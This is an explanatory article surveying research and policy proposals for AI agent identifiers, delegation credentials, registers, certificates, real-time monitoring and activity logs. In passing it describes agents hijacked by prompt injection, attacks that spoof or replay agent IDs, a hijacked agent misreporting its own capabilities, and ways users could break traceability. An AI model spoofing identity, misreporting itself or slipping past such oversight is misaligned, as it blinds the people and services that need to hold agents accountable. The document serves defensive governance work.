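# Identifiers and Registration for AI Agents: Research Proposals and Policy Responses

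## What agent identifiers are and why researchers proposed them

An agent identifier is a unique string that refers to one AI agent, as a number plate refers to one car. AI agents are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, with limited human direction. Since late 2023, researchers and lawyers have proposed that agents carry identifiers when they deal with websites, banks and people, that a person or company be responsible for every agent, or that a public body keep a register of agents. The proposals differ widely in what they would identify and for whose benefit, but they respond to roughly the same concern, that agents act in places where nobody can tell whose they are.

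Suppose a user sets an agent to look for films, books and bargains on search engines, discussion forums and shopping sites, and leaves it running. The agent then malfunctions, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because someone hid malicious instructions in a page it read (a "prompt injection"). It starts spamming the forums and flooding the shops with malformed requests, and the user doesn't notice. Each site's operator sees only what the agent does there and can block it, but the agent carries on elsewhere. No operator can tell that the same agent is disrupting other sites, who its user is, or whom to contact.

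Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use a case like this one in *IDs for AI Systems* and credit the idea to Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard. In their example, every request carries an ID, so the sites can report the agent to the company that runs it. Several complaints about one ID give that company a reason to investigate, shut the agent down and tell the user. They concede that it is unclear how much harm such disruption would do and that the company might not respond.

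### The parties involved

One agent can involve several parties. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, gives the example of a scheduling assistant. OpenAI is the developer because it built GPT-4, the underlying model. Another company writes the app, with its own instructions and email templates, and OpenAI supplies the infrastructure, so they share the role of deployer, the party that runs the agent and offers it to users. The customer who asks the app for a meeting is the user. The company whose email system carries the invitations is a service provider, the term for whoever runs a website, bank, telephone network or other service that an agent uses.

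The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, usually the user. The principal may not be the user when an employee uses an agent for a firm's work. In that case, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the employee, the managers who review the agent's actions and the firm itself could each bear some of the responsibility.

An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, memory and tools. Chan, Wei and colleagues compare instances to operating system processes, which are numbered so that the system can tell apart two open copies of the same program. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently, for example, if one has a careful user and the other has just accepted an attacker's instructions. Most of the disagreement over what an identifier should refer to stems from this difference.

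Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree. In their view, a system is more of an agent the harder its goals are, the more varied the settings it can handle, the better it adapts to surprises and the less supervision it needs. They see no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. This is a sensible way to describe the technology, but it is awkward for anyone drafting a rule, because a rule that requires identifiers has to specify which systems it covers.

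### Identifiers, credentials and registers

Discussions of the subject often confuse identifiers, credentials and registers. An identifier lets a shop, for example, recognise an agent that visited yesterday and use the same string as other shops when complaining about the agent. A delegation credential shows the shop on whose authority the agent acts. It is a signed record that a named principal authorised the agent to do stated things, such as spending up to 200 dollars on groceries before Friday, and the principal can revoke it. A register is a record of agents, or of the companies that provide them, that a public or accredited body keeps and that others can consult.

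An identifier, a credential and a registration can each exist without the others. A random string lets a shop recognise a returning agent without revealing who sent it. A valid credential proves that a customer gave permission, but ten copies of the agent might be presenting it at once. A company can appear in a register even if the shop cannot check whether the agent at its checkout belongs to that company. The questions in *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*, a 2026 Tech Policy Press essay, are who authorised the agent, to do what, for how long, and whether anyone can verify or revoke the permission. These all concern credentials, and even a perfect identifier would not answer them.

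An agent ID is an identifier together with the information attached to it, such as the deployer's name or past incidents. Identity binding means linking an agent or its actions to a legal person. It does not require publishing the person's name. As Chan, Wei and colleagues describe it, only authorised parties might see the name, or a counterparty might learn only that a real person is responsible.

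### What existing means of identification leave out

The internet already has plenty of ways to recognise a visitor, and a sceptic may fairly ask why agents need another.

| Existing means | What it shows | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | The network connection a request came from | Which agent sent the request, and for whom |
| API key (a code that admits a program to one service) | Which user or device holds the key | Whether the same agent is active on other services |
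| OAuth token (the mechanism behind "log in with" buttons) | That a user let a piece of software into an account | The legal person behind a pseudonymous account, and which instance is acting |
| User account | Which customer's activity this is | Which of the customer's agents did it |
| Watermark (a hidden signal in AI output) | That an AI system produced a text, image or sound | Which instance produced it, and who runs it |
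| CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) | Whether the visitor seems human | Which agent it is, if it is one |
| System card (a developer's report on a system's tests and limits) | How the system behaves in general | What this instance is doing, and on whose behalf |

Investigators may be able to trace an agent's user through IP addresses, without agent IDs. Chan, Kolt and colleagues imagine a user whose agent makes scam calls through sub-agents, which are agents it starts to do parts of the task. If the telephone company has recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, the police can go to the internet providers, perhaps with a warrant, and trace the calls back to the user. On the paper's conservative reading, IDs would save time here but might not enable anything that was impossible before. Existing tools may therefore be enough for a serious crime, but they are poorly suited to thousands of small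 malfunctions, for which the police would not seek warrants.

OAuth tokens come closest to what ordinary commerce needs. When an agent logs in through its user's account, the service can by default attribute the agent's actions to that user, and a bank that has checked its customer's identity also knows the user's legal name. But Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that some services know only a pseudonym. They also find no comparable mechanism for two agents that deal directly with each other, or for parties other than the user, such as an insurer that has taken on some of the risk.

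The others have more obvious limits. An API key identifies its holder, and a service can revoke it, but the agent from the opening case could still spam the next forum. Watermarks mark content, but much of what an agent does, such as buying a ticket, produces no content to mark. System cards become outdated. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the card. They suggest letting agents skip CAPTCHAs by presenting an ID.

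Browsers and bots identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string, but any bot can claim to be Chrome. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes a cycle in which platforms update their blocklists and scrapers rename themselves. In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity AI stop its shopping agent, Comet, from using Amazon's store. Amazon alleges that Comet posed as a human customer by identifying itself as Google Chrome, according to the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal.

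Amazon knew whom to write to. But the human creator of Rathbun, an agent that ran on the software OpenClaw and produced an aggrieved blog post, was difficult to identify, according to Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*.

### Three aims

The proposals share three aims but weigh them differently. One is accountability, meaning that some person or company answers for what an agent did. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they show how easily this fails. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Each party can blame the others, because the developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the agent away from the credit card, and the airline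 could have insisted on a human's consent. Accountability also makes strangers more willing to deal with agents. Chan and colleagues compare this to ride-hailing, where passengers get into the car partly because the company has verified the driver.

Another aim is to find out which instance caused an incident, what started it, and who can stop it. Sub-agents make this harder. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe that stopping an agent may mean stopping its sub-agents too, and that nobody has a method for determining when an agent has created one.

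The remaining aim is to let authorities see how people use agents overall. Chan, Ezell and colleagues call this visibility, which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Some harms show up only in aggregate. Their example is an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff for a company over many years. A bias in its choices might be invisible at any one firm but obvious across hundreds, so a regulator would need to look for patterns across firms more than for individual culprits.

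These aims require different designs. For accountability, an identifier must lead to a legal person, though the name can stay sealed until a court asks for it. Tracing requires identifying the exact instance and a contact who can shut it down immediately, while the user's name matters less. An overall view depends on broad participation, because if only well-behaved firms join, the picture will be distorted however precise each entry is.

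Advocates of delegation credentials prioritise accountability, as do advocates of registers, whether they would make registration compulsory or offer legal benefits in return. Work on IDs for each instance leans towards tracing incidents. Chan, Kolt and colleagues tentatively suggest attaching three pieces of information, including a database of past incidents and links to parent and child instances. Work that combines identifiers with monitoring and activity logs prioritises an overall view of agents.

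### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

Shavit and colleagues spend about a page on identifiers, one of seven practices they propose for deployers, developers and users. They suggest that identifiers could deter harm that can't otherwise be prevented. Someone using an agent to scam strangers, for example, may think twice if he expects the police to trace the scam back to him. Each instance of an agent would have a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about its user and anything else needed to hold someone responsible. That might include the underlying model, its certifications, and the data centre and chip on which the agent runs, so that somebody could switch it off there.

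They would keep identification optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, to limit surveillance of how people use AI. In dealings that involve private data or money, though, the other side could demand an identifier before going further. They expect bad actors to have strong reasons to fake identifiers. They also admit that identifiers do little to help a victim who never interacts with the agent, as when an agent helps a hacker develop an exploit. They say their practices, taken together, are insufficient against today's risks, "let alone mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI".

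In 2024, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI was lead author of two papers that developed the idea further. *Visibility into AI Agents* considered identifiers together with real-time monitoring and activity logs, and *IDs for AI Systems* described what an ID for a single instance of a system might contain.

Zittrain brought the subject to general readers in July 2024 with an essay in The Atlantic, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now". *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), covers the argument at greater length. His examples are older than language models. The Morris worm, a program released on the early internet in 1988, spread much further than its author intended. Years later, two Amazon sellers each set a simple rule for pricing a used book based on the other's price, and together the rules drove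 the price into the millions of dollars. Zittrain worries most that a person can set an agent going, pay for years of computing in advance and then forget about it. He imagines someone spending 500 dollars on an agent that harasses an enemy wherever the enemy appears online, then losing interest while the agent carries on.

Zittrain argues that agents should owe their users something like the loyalty that a financial adviser owes a client. He also wants agents to halt after a certain number of steps until a human restarts them. This resembles the "time to live" carried by each packet of data on the internet, which is the maximum number of hops it can make between machines before routers drop it. A label showing that an agent was allowed a million steps would then serve as a warning.

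Last, he asks for agents to be identifiable, with a licence plate for each instance and a complementary label on network traffic showing that an agent sent it, along with some way to reach the person or process behind it. As with cars, a witness could report the plate without learning the driver's name. To encourage adoption, he suggests capping the liability of those who use the labels. Agents without labels would attract suspicion, and a pizzeria might hesitate to fill an unlabelled order for a thousand pizzas. The cap would appeal to companies that expect to be sued, but it would do little to tempt the man with the 500-dollar grudge, so stopping him would depend on others being suspicious of his unlabelled agent.

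Zittrain also complains that no inventory exists of where people have deployed these models. He compares them to asbestos, a useful material that later had to be found and removed. His main reason for urgency is that agents are much easier to label while they are still being built in than afterward.

Lawyers were working on the problem at the same time. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2024), first posted that April, drew on the law of agency to call for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. In October, *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (Hadfield, 2024) warned of the economic damage that agents beyond the law's reach could do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025), on which Hadfield was a senior author, treated identity binding as a subject of its own. By August 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu had described in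 AI Frontiers a design in which an agent registers with a third party that knows its principal and can trace the agent back to that principal when necessary. The first bills on the subject also date from 2026.

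## Identifiers attached to each running agent

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system its own ID, for the same reason that each aircraft has its own tail number. Regulators and airlines use the tail number to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. A record for the whole model line would not be enough, since two planes of the same type can be in very different condition.

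With such IDs, the shops and forums in the opening case could block the malfunctioning agent while still serving the deployer's other customers. A bank could also check an agent's ID before deciding whether to do business with it.

In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to researchers who work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), Chan gives a further reason for agent IDs. He expects alignment to fail sometimes, because training may not carry over to situations that developers didn't foresee and because competition may push companies to release agents too early. But an agent has to act on the world to do harm. To scam someone, it must reach that person and get money moved, so it will fail if everyone it needs refuses to deal with it, however badly its training went. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, since it holds even if nobody understands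 the agent's inner workings. People do need grounds for refusing, and an ID is one way to provide them.

### What an ID contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues describe an ID as a container for an identifier and some attributes. They assume an identifier of the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, and the part after it is unique to one instance. If the deployer swaps the underlying model, the system part changes, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 count as different systems. The identifier can be random, or it can encode information such as the exact time the instance started. Like a washing machine's serial number, it mainly serves as a reference to which others can attach information.

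An attribute is any information that could be relevant to the instance. It may describe behaviour (past incidents), properties (test results), context (the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions to the system) or relationships (which other instances this one has started). The ID can contain an attribute directly or link to it.

Attributes also differ in breadth. A record of incidents might cover one instance, everything one user's agents have done, every case in which a given version of GPT-4 caused trouble at a hospital, or all versions of GPT-4 together. Breadth matters because most instances are new. A bank dealing with a chat session that began a minute ago would learn more from the record of the whole system, since the session has no history of its own.

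For a first version, Chan, Kolt and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers link to a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of the instance's parents and children. Only the identifier and the links to its parents and children would be specific to the instance. They would add incidents involving the individual instance later, if future agents run long enough to build up a record. They present the links as a simple way to test whether identifying instances is useful. They also propose rules for when a copied or altered agent needs a new ID.

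By 2026, developers had built something similar to the attribute half of this container. Under A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a standard web address. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, the card lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. These entries describe a service that anyone may call, but they don't cover past incidents or identify which instance answers.

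### Who sees which part

A service provider would receive the ID as text along with the agent's request. Users could open it through an icon in the chat window, and other agents would receive it with each message. Auditors and regulators would normally see it later, in records or from someone who received it directly. Some recipients would have to pass it on. A bank that carries out an agent's payment should show the ID to the person being paid, and a social network could put it behind an icon on the agent's post.

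Some of the information in an agent's ID should be visible only to certain parties. If an ID contains the user's identity, Chan, Kolt and colleagues think that perhaps only government authorities should have access to it. The system prompt is a harder case, because it may contain both the user's private details and a "jailbreak", an instruction written to defeat the system's safeguards. A shop has a legitimate interest in knowing about the jailbreak but not the private details, so the deployer could process the prompt and disclose only whether it contains a jailbreak. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a comparable scheme, in which an agent reveals a subset of its attributes depending on who is checking and why. Its unique identifier is cryptographic and needs no central provider.

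Selective disclosure is hard to enforce once information leaves the deployer. A government office that learns a user's name can pass it on, a data breach can expose the whole database, and timestamps in incident reports may identify a user even if no name appears. Deployers would also have to decide how long to keep an ID available after the instance stops. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point to the fixed periods for which financial institutions must keep records. Victims may complain weeks after a scam call, so deleting the ID at the end of a session would defeat much of its purpose.

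### When a recipient can trust an ID

An ID that anyone can forge is worse than none, because people will rely on it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues list four conditions that a recipient needs before trusting an ID:

- The ID that arrives is the same as the one its issuer created.
- The issuer named on the ID did in fact create it.
- The ID belongs to the instance that presents it.
- The recipient trusts the issuer.

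They call an ID system verifiable if it defends against the attacks on the first three conditions, and they suggest an existing technology to counter each one.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Suggested defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Alters the ID on its way from the issuer to the recipient | TLS, the encryption that already protects most web traffic |
| ID spoofing | Writes a false ID and claims that it came from the issuer | A digital signature by the issuer, perhaps with a trusted third party confirming who owns the signing key |
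| Instance spoofing | Presents a genuine ID on behalf of a different agent | Binding the ID to each output, as the C2PA standard binds claims about origin to an image or video |

Tampering and ID spoofing are old problems with well-tested remedies, but instance spoofing is harder to address. An attacker could copy the ID of a well-behaved shopping agent and send spam under it, and the signature on the ID would still be valid because the ID is genuine. Binding the ID to the agent's messages helps if the deployer signs each message together with the ID, since the attacker can't sign new messages. This works as long as the deployer runs the agent and guards the key.

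The defence weakens when users run agents on their own computers, where the key is stored alongside the agent. *AI Identity* describes agents as cloneable because anyone with access can copy the software package, model file or access key indefinitely, and nothing cryptographic distinguishes the copies. The threat model in *AgentDID* (2026) also covers attackers who replay a valid credential outside its intended context, or who take control of an agent and make it misreport its own capabilities or workload.

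*VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes an "Agent Identity Document" that lists an agent's components and a method for checking each, so that a counterparty need not trust whoever hosts the agent. For a trading agent, the document might name the language model and the source of its price data, with a separate way to verify each. The agent's ID is a hash of the document, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so any change to the document produces a different ID. This ties the ID more firmly, though not completely, to the agent's components.

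Chan, Kolt and colleagues deliberately leave out whether the recipient trusts the issuer and whether the attributes are accurate. They note that an ID can be verifiable without its attributes being accurate. A careless deployer can sign an ID that links to the wrong system card, and a dishonest one can omit incidents. Either ID would pass every technical check and still mislead the shop. So would the ID of an agent that an attacker has hijacked through a prompt injection, because the ID remains genuine. Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose regular audits to address inaccurate attributes.

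They also worry that if the technical checks fail, an attacker's agent could pose as someone else's while sending spam or hacking. The innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence.

### An investigation into scam calls

With IDs in place, the investigation of the scam calls that Chan, Kolt and colleagues imagine would go like this:

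1. A user starts an agent and tells it to carry out scam phone calls.
2. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and directs each one to call people through a telephone service.
3. Each sub-agent presents its ID to the telephone company. The ID contains information about the deployer and a link to the original agent's ID.
4. The telephone company connects the calls and writes the sub-agent's ID into the record of each one.
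5. Some of the victims complain to the telephone company, which notifies the police.
6. The police go through the call records and contact the sub-agents' deployers, perhaps with a warrant for their logs.
7. The police and the deployers follow the links from child to parent and reach the original agent and its user.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time compared with tracing IP addresses, and that seems about right. If deployers run the sub-agents, the IP addresses would probably lead to the deployers' computers, and the police would still have to ask each deployer which customer's agent was calling at that moment. A deployer could work this out from its logs, but an ID makes it clear immediately.

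Saving time may be worth more than the word "only" suggests, because the calls continue during the investigation. If two victims complain about different callers, the telephone company could see from the IDs that both callers have the same parent. It could then cut off every caller with that parent before the police open a file. IP addresses wouldn't show the connection if the callers ran with different deployers.

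All of this depends on the link between parent and child, the least secure part of the design. A deployer can record the link when one of its instances starts another through its own software, but not when a user writes a program that passes output from one company's agent to another's. Chan, Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that deployers would miss systems that users assemble this way, and that a user can break a link by pasting an old conversation into a new session. A deployer could look for similar inputs across one user's instances, but the researchers consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only where the stakes are high. Even that wouldn't reveal links across companies unless the companies shared data.

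The scammer could also choose a deployer that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents himself. They suggest that the telephone company could respond by requiring an ID before giving an agent access.

### Certifying what an agent does

A genuine ID can belong to a badly behaved agent, so Chan, Wei and colleagues pair IDs with certificates in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. A certificate is a claim about an agent's operation, behaviour or properties that others can check and the certifier can revoke. The user, the deployer or an outside auditor could make the claim. It might cover which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without human approval, whether it deletes sensitive information after a transaction, or how capable it is. Weaker agents may be more susceptible to prompt injections from stronger ones, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than it.

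Suppose a user is about to exchange files with a stranger's agent and wants to know that nobody has hijacked it. In the 2024 paper's version of this case, a trusted third party scans the agent's interaction history for prompt injections and adds a certificate to its ID. The third party could send the certificate directly to the user, but without an identifier the user couldn't tell which agent it referred to. This use of IDs is more distinctive than the scam case because no existing tool does the same job. The drawback is that the third party sees the whole history. It could instead test the agent's behavior at the time and link the results to the ID, although an agent might pass a short test and still carry a hidden instruction.

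Certificates could also improve agents in general. If customers prefer agents certified for good conduct, developers have a reason to build agents that qualify. A bank willing to reverse payments by hijacked agents may also need an auditor to certify that a hijacking took place.

A certificate sometimes adds little. For example, a company that buys code from a programming agent can test the code, so it doesn't need to care how reliable the agent is in general. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect stronger demand for certificates in high-stakes negotiations, government work and regulated fields such as health.

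Much of what a customer would like to know about an agent is not yet knowable. Nobody can put a useful limit on the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and a certificate that implied otherwise would give false comfort. Certifiers can also be careless. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, which certified the privacy policies of websites, often without any checks. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This is a case of adverse selection, in which the worst sites have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get. A careless certifier of agents would attract scammers for the same reason. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

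### Who would ask for IDs

Users gain little from identifying their own agents, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues expect the demand for IDs to come from governments, service providers and anyone else who deals with agents. A government could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment, as many banks must already check a customer's identity. Large companies could avoid agents without IDs, and a personal assistant could turn away an agent whose ID shows it has been jailbroken.

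Service providers have the most direct means of requiring IDs. They can offer plugins, software that connects an AI system to a service, and require an ID to use them. In 2024, this requirement seemed worth accepting because agents handled plugins much better than ordinary web pages. But anyone can write a plugin that doesn't ask for an ID, so the provider may have to restrict the service itself. Chan, Wei and colleagues consider the matter urgent because agents may soon use ordinary web pages well enough to ignore special channels such as plugins.

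The 2024 paper recommends IDs selectively, for services through which an agent can do a lot in the world. These include services for large financial transactions, such as purchases and stock trades, and services for contacting people, such as telephone, messaging and crowdwork platforms, where an agent could persuade or pay humans to act for it. Agents without IDs would still be able to use these services, but the services could limit how many requests they make. This would contain the damage from a runaway agent and do little harm to a person whose agent makes three purchases a week.

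This approach is not entirely consistent with the scam scenario, which suggested refusing telephone access to agents without an ID. In his later talk, Chan goes further and imagines platforms blocking every agent that lacks a valid ID, so that each agent they admit leaves an audit trail. Limiting requests would do little to stop a patient scammer with one convincing agent, but a complete block would shut out honest people who run their own agents and have no deployer to issue an ID.

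Both policies assume that a service can tell which visitors are agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues see no great difficulty for services that deal only with agents. But people and ordinary programs, which will never have IDs, also visit a typical website, so a missing ID there doesn't show that a visitor is an agent. As a stopgap, the researchers suggest tests similar to CAPTCHAs, which work only as long as agents behave differently from people and other software.

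Given these uncertainties, Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend only limited experimentation, in which deployers try out IDs and some high-stakes services reward their use. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and they report no trial. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists identifiers for instances among several emerging approaches and says it is too early to tell whether they will work at scale. An article in AI Frontiers says society lacks the means to identify and track agents.

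### Recognition and the example of HTTPS

Chan, Wei and colleagues note that IDs, unlike some other safeguards, are only useful if other parties recognise them. An "undo" function, by contrast, protects a user even if no one else has one. If only one forum accepts IDs, it can recognise a returning agent but cannot learn from other services' complaints. Deployers then have little reason to issue IDs, and services have little reason to ask for them.

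The proposal's main precedent for getting past this point is HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. A website presents a certificate that shows it controls its domain name, and the browser uses information in the certificate to set up a secure connection. No central authority enforced HTTPS. According to Chan, Kolt and colleagues, it gradually became the norm as people learned of its benefits and browsers, search engines and campaigners pushed for it. Browsers warned users about sites without it. A browser add-on called HTTPS Everywhere switched users to the encrypted version of a site if one existed, and browsers later made this the default. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, issued certificates automatically.

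One proposal is a counterpart to Let's Encrypt for people who run their own agents. Agent-building software could automatically request an ID and attach it to the agent. Otherwise, if a service required IDs, these people would have to use a deployer or go without the service.

HTTPS is an encouraging example, but agents are a harder case. An issuer can automatically confirm that someone controls a website's domain, and a browser can reject an invalid certificate without asking anyone. No such check would show that an agent is safe, and Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that it remains unclear what information would justify refusing to deal with one. Agents also have no obvious counterpart to the browser, which almost everyone uses to reach websites. The closest may be companies such as Cloudflare, which filter out bots for many sites. Chan suggests in his talk that their tools could require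 IDs.

Companies might also build several ID systems that don't work together. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects private companies to build most of the systems that agents need, much as private actors championed HTTPS. The one clear task he sees for governments is letting agents' counterparties verify government-issued IDs. But a platform might make its ID system work only with agents it developed itself, to keep customers from leaving. Similarly, businesses can't move their reviews from Google Maps to Yelp. Chan had seen no evidence of this problem among agents when he wrote, but recommended that governments monitor it.

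A bad system that everyone recognises could be worse than several incompatible ones. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another how to route internet traffic. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and the protocol cannot check the claim. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. Engineers have since developed a verifiable version, but networks have been slow to adopt it, partly because each gains little until enough others have switched. If services came to rely on agent IDs that were easy to spoof, those IDs would probably be just as hard to replace.

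## Identifiers combined with monitoring and activity logs

An ID helps people find whoever is responsible for an agent, but only after someone has noticed that the agent is causing trouble. The investigation into scam calls, for example, also needed victims who complained, a telephone company that kept records and deployers that kept logs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues treat identifiers as one of three complementary measures. An agent identifier indicates whether an AI agent took part in an interaction and, in some versions, which one. Real-time monitoring automatically analyzes what agents are doing so that someone can step in while they are doing it. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later work out what happened.

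The proposal starts with agents that a deployer runs for its users. The deployer already receives all of such an agent's inputs and outputs, so it can label, check and record requests without the user's help. Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, because in early 2024 the most capable models were available only through them.

### Three choices about the identifier

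Chan and colleagues use "identifier" broadly. It can mean a string unique to one agent, a watermark on an image, or a line in a web request showing that some agent sent it. The designer of an identifier has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is.

Whether an output should carry an identifier depends partly on its format and partly on what it does. Adding an identifying line to a request is simple, but a hostile user may be able to strip a watermark from a picture. An agent that drafts a shopping list probably needs no identifier until it places the order. Some outputs, such as requests for computing power, might need one only above a certain size.

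Several parties might have a reason to see an agent's identifier. When an agent makes a payment, these could include the bank, the recipient and the company that runs the bank's software interface. Other agents may also need to see it if the risk comes from agents dealing with one another.

How specific the identifier should be depends on its purpose. A label showing only that an AI agent acted is enough for a rule that bots must disclose themselves, or for statistics on how often agents act in high-risk settings. Investigating an incident requires an identifier for the particular agent.

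### What an agent card contains

Chan and colleagues call the information attached to an identifier an agent card. They list many more possible contents for it than the three items that Chan, Kolt and colleagues later suggested for a first version of an ID.

| Part of the card | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| The underlying system | Test results on how autonomous and how general it is; past incidents; signs of dangerous capabilities; other models it derives from |
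| The instance | Who or what started it; its goal; its tools, permissions and planned lifetime; the sector it works in; how many people it could affect and how severely; how easily a human can oversee it |
| The parties involved | The user; the developers; the compute provider, which supplies the hardware; the services the agent can use; any people it has dealt with |

A regulator investigating a scam would learn from the card which deployer to contact. A fuller card would help more, but it takes more work to compile and reveals more about the user, so Chan and colleagues would ask for more detail when the activity is riskier.

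A card this detailed already depends on monitoring and logs, because nobody could complete it when the agent starts. The entry for the agent's goal covers both what the user asked for and what the system appears to be pursuing, and someone has to watch the agent to learn the second part. The list of people the agent has dealt with also grows as it works.

Others now use the term differently. Google's Agent Card, for example, only describes a service. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) calls for a card that works like a nutrition label inside a company, with evidence that the agent has access only to the data and tools it needs. It also calls for an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are active, because employees are creating thousands of agents without clear accountability. This would let executives see their own company's agents, whereas Chan and colleagues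 also want outsiders to see them.

### Watching agents and reconstructing what they did

Monitoring has to be largely automatic because agents act too fast and in too many places for people to follow. It doesn't require storing the data. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes harmful messages instantly without keeping the chat. Monitoring without storage matters to businesses that don't want a deployer to hold their secrets. Some cloud providers have already promised certain customers not to log their use of language models, while still scanning it for abuse.

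Because monitoring software must respond immediately, it works best for enforcing clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, bans on leaking sensitive data and caps on usage. It could also flag an agent that is gaining unusual influence, for instance by making very large transactions or running many sub-agents. The deployer could then pause the activity until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud.

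The biased hiring agent would probably pass every such check, because no single rejection has to look wrong. Finding the bias requires records covering years of decisions. Logs can record which tools an agent used, what the tools returned and how the agent managed its memory. The deployer's logs are better for understanding how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, and the service provider's for understanding what happened to the service. Investigators may need both long after the agent has stopped, because some harms appear late. They may also have to combine the logs of several agents if a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory and instructions. They can use what they learn to improve the monitoring.

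Reconstructing an incident takes more than a list of the agent's actions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, calls for a record of the agent's context (all the text and other data available to the model) throughout its work. It also calls for tamper-resistant records of changes to memory, and for a record of how much autonomy the agent had, both by design and in practice. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), deployers may be unable to monitor some of this information adequately, including context that users supply, and current memory systems may not support an investigation.

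Logs also lose much of their value without identifiers. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents and found monitoring or records of the agent's steps clearly present in 37 and partly present in 23. But such a record can show that an agent called a service without showing who authorised the call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists logging and identity as foundational controls and recommends IDs that distinguish instances. Without such IDs, an investigator with a complete log of ten identical sub-agents couldn't tell which one deleted a file.

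Chan and colleagues propose limiting what each party learns by varying how much information it can access and how detailed that information is. A statistics office might receive only totals, while an investigator who showed a compelling need could obtain records that name a user. They cite the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which collects the identities of traders above a certain size to add up the positions they hold through different brokers.

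### An example with 5,000 small trades

Chan and colleagues point out that one agent rapidly moving money may be harmless, while a vast number of agents doing the same could crash a market. They also cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to one another's activity. A hypothetical case shows how identifiers, monitoring and activity logs would work together.

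Suppose 5,000 people each have an agent that manages their savings. The agents come from four deployers but use the same underlying model. A false rumour spreads about a small company, and within a minute each agent sells 200 of its shares. Each sale is legal, small and arguably prudent, but together they put a million shares on the market and the price collapses.

With identifiers alone, the stock exchange would have a list of 5,000 agents that had broken no rule. With monitoring alone, it would see a rush of selling but couldn't tell the agents' orders from everyone else's, so it would have to halt all trading in the share. With logs alone, investigators could explain the collapse only after the savers had lost their money. They would also struggle to match the deployers' records to the exchange's, because the two sets of records would have no common identifier for each agent.

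With identifiers, monitoring and activity logs all in place, each order arrives with an identifier and a card that names the model. The exchange's software adds up the sales by agents that use that model. When the total passes a threshold, the exchange holds those orders until the users confirm them, and everyone else keeps trading. The deployers can then see in the logs that all the agents had read the same false post, so they know what to fix.

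This works only if someone sees all the orders. Each deployer would see only about a quarter of them, which might never reach the threshold, while the exchange sees the total. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Chan and colleagues suggest that correlated price movements could be a sign of collusion between agents, but honest shops also raise their prices together when their costs rise. Such a flag is a reason to read the logs, but it would be unfair to punish anyone based on it alone.

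### Agents that users run themselves

As with IDs, users can escape these measures by running agents without a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to extend the measures to such agents.

The first relies on compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware on which agents run. A large deployment, which could mean thousands of agents working for one person, uses enough hardware to be noticeable. Renting that hardware may also be cheaper than owning it. A provider that found such a deployment could ask the customer to prove that it had adopted measures such as identifiers and logs.

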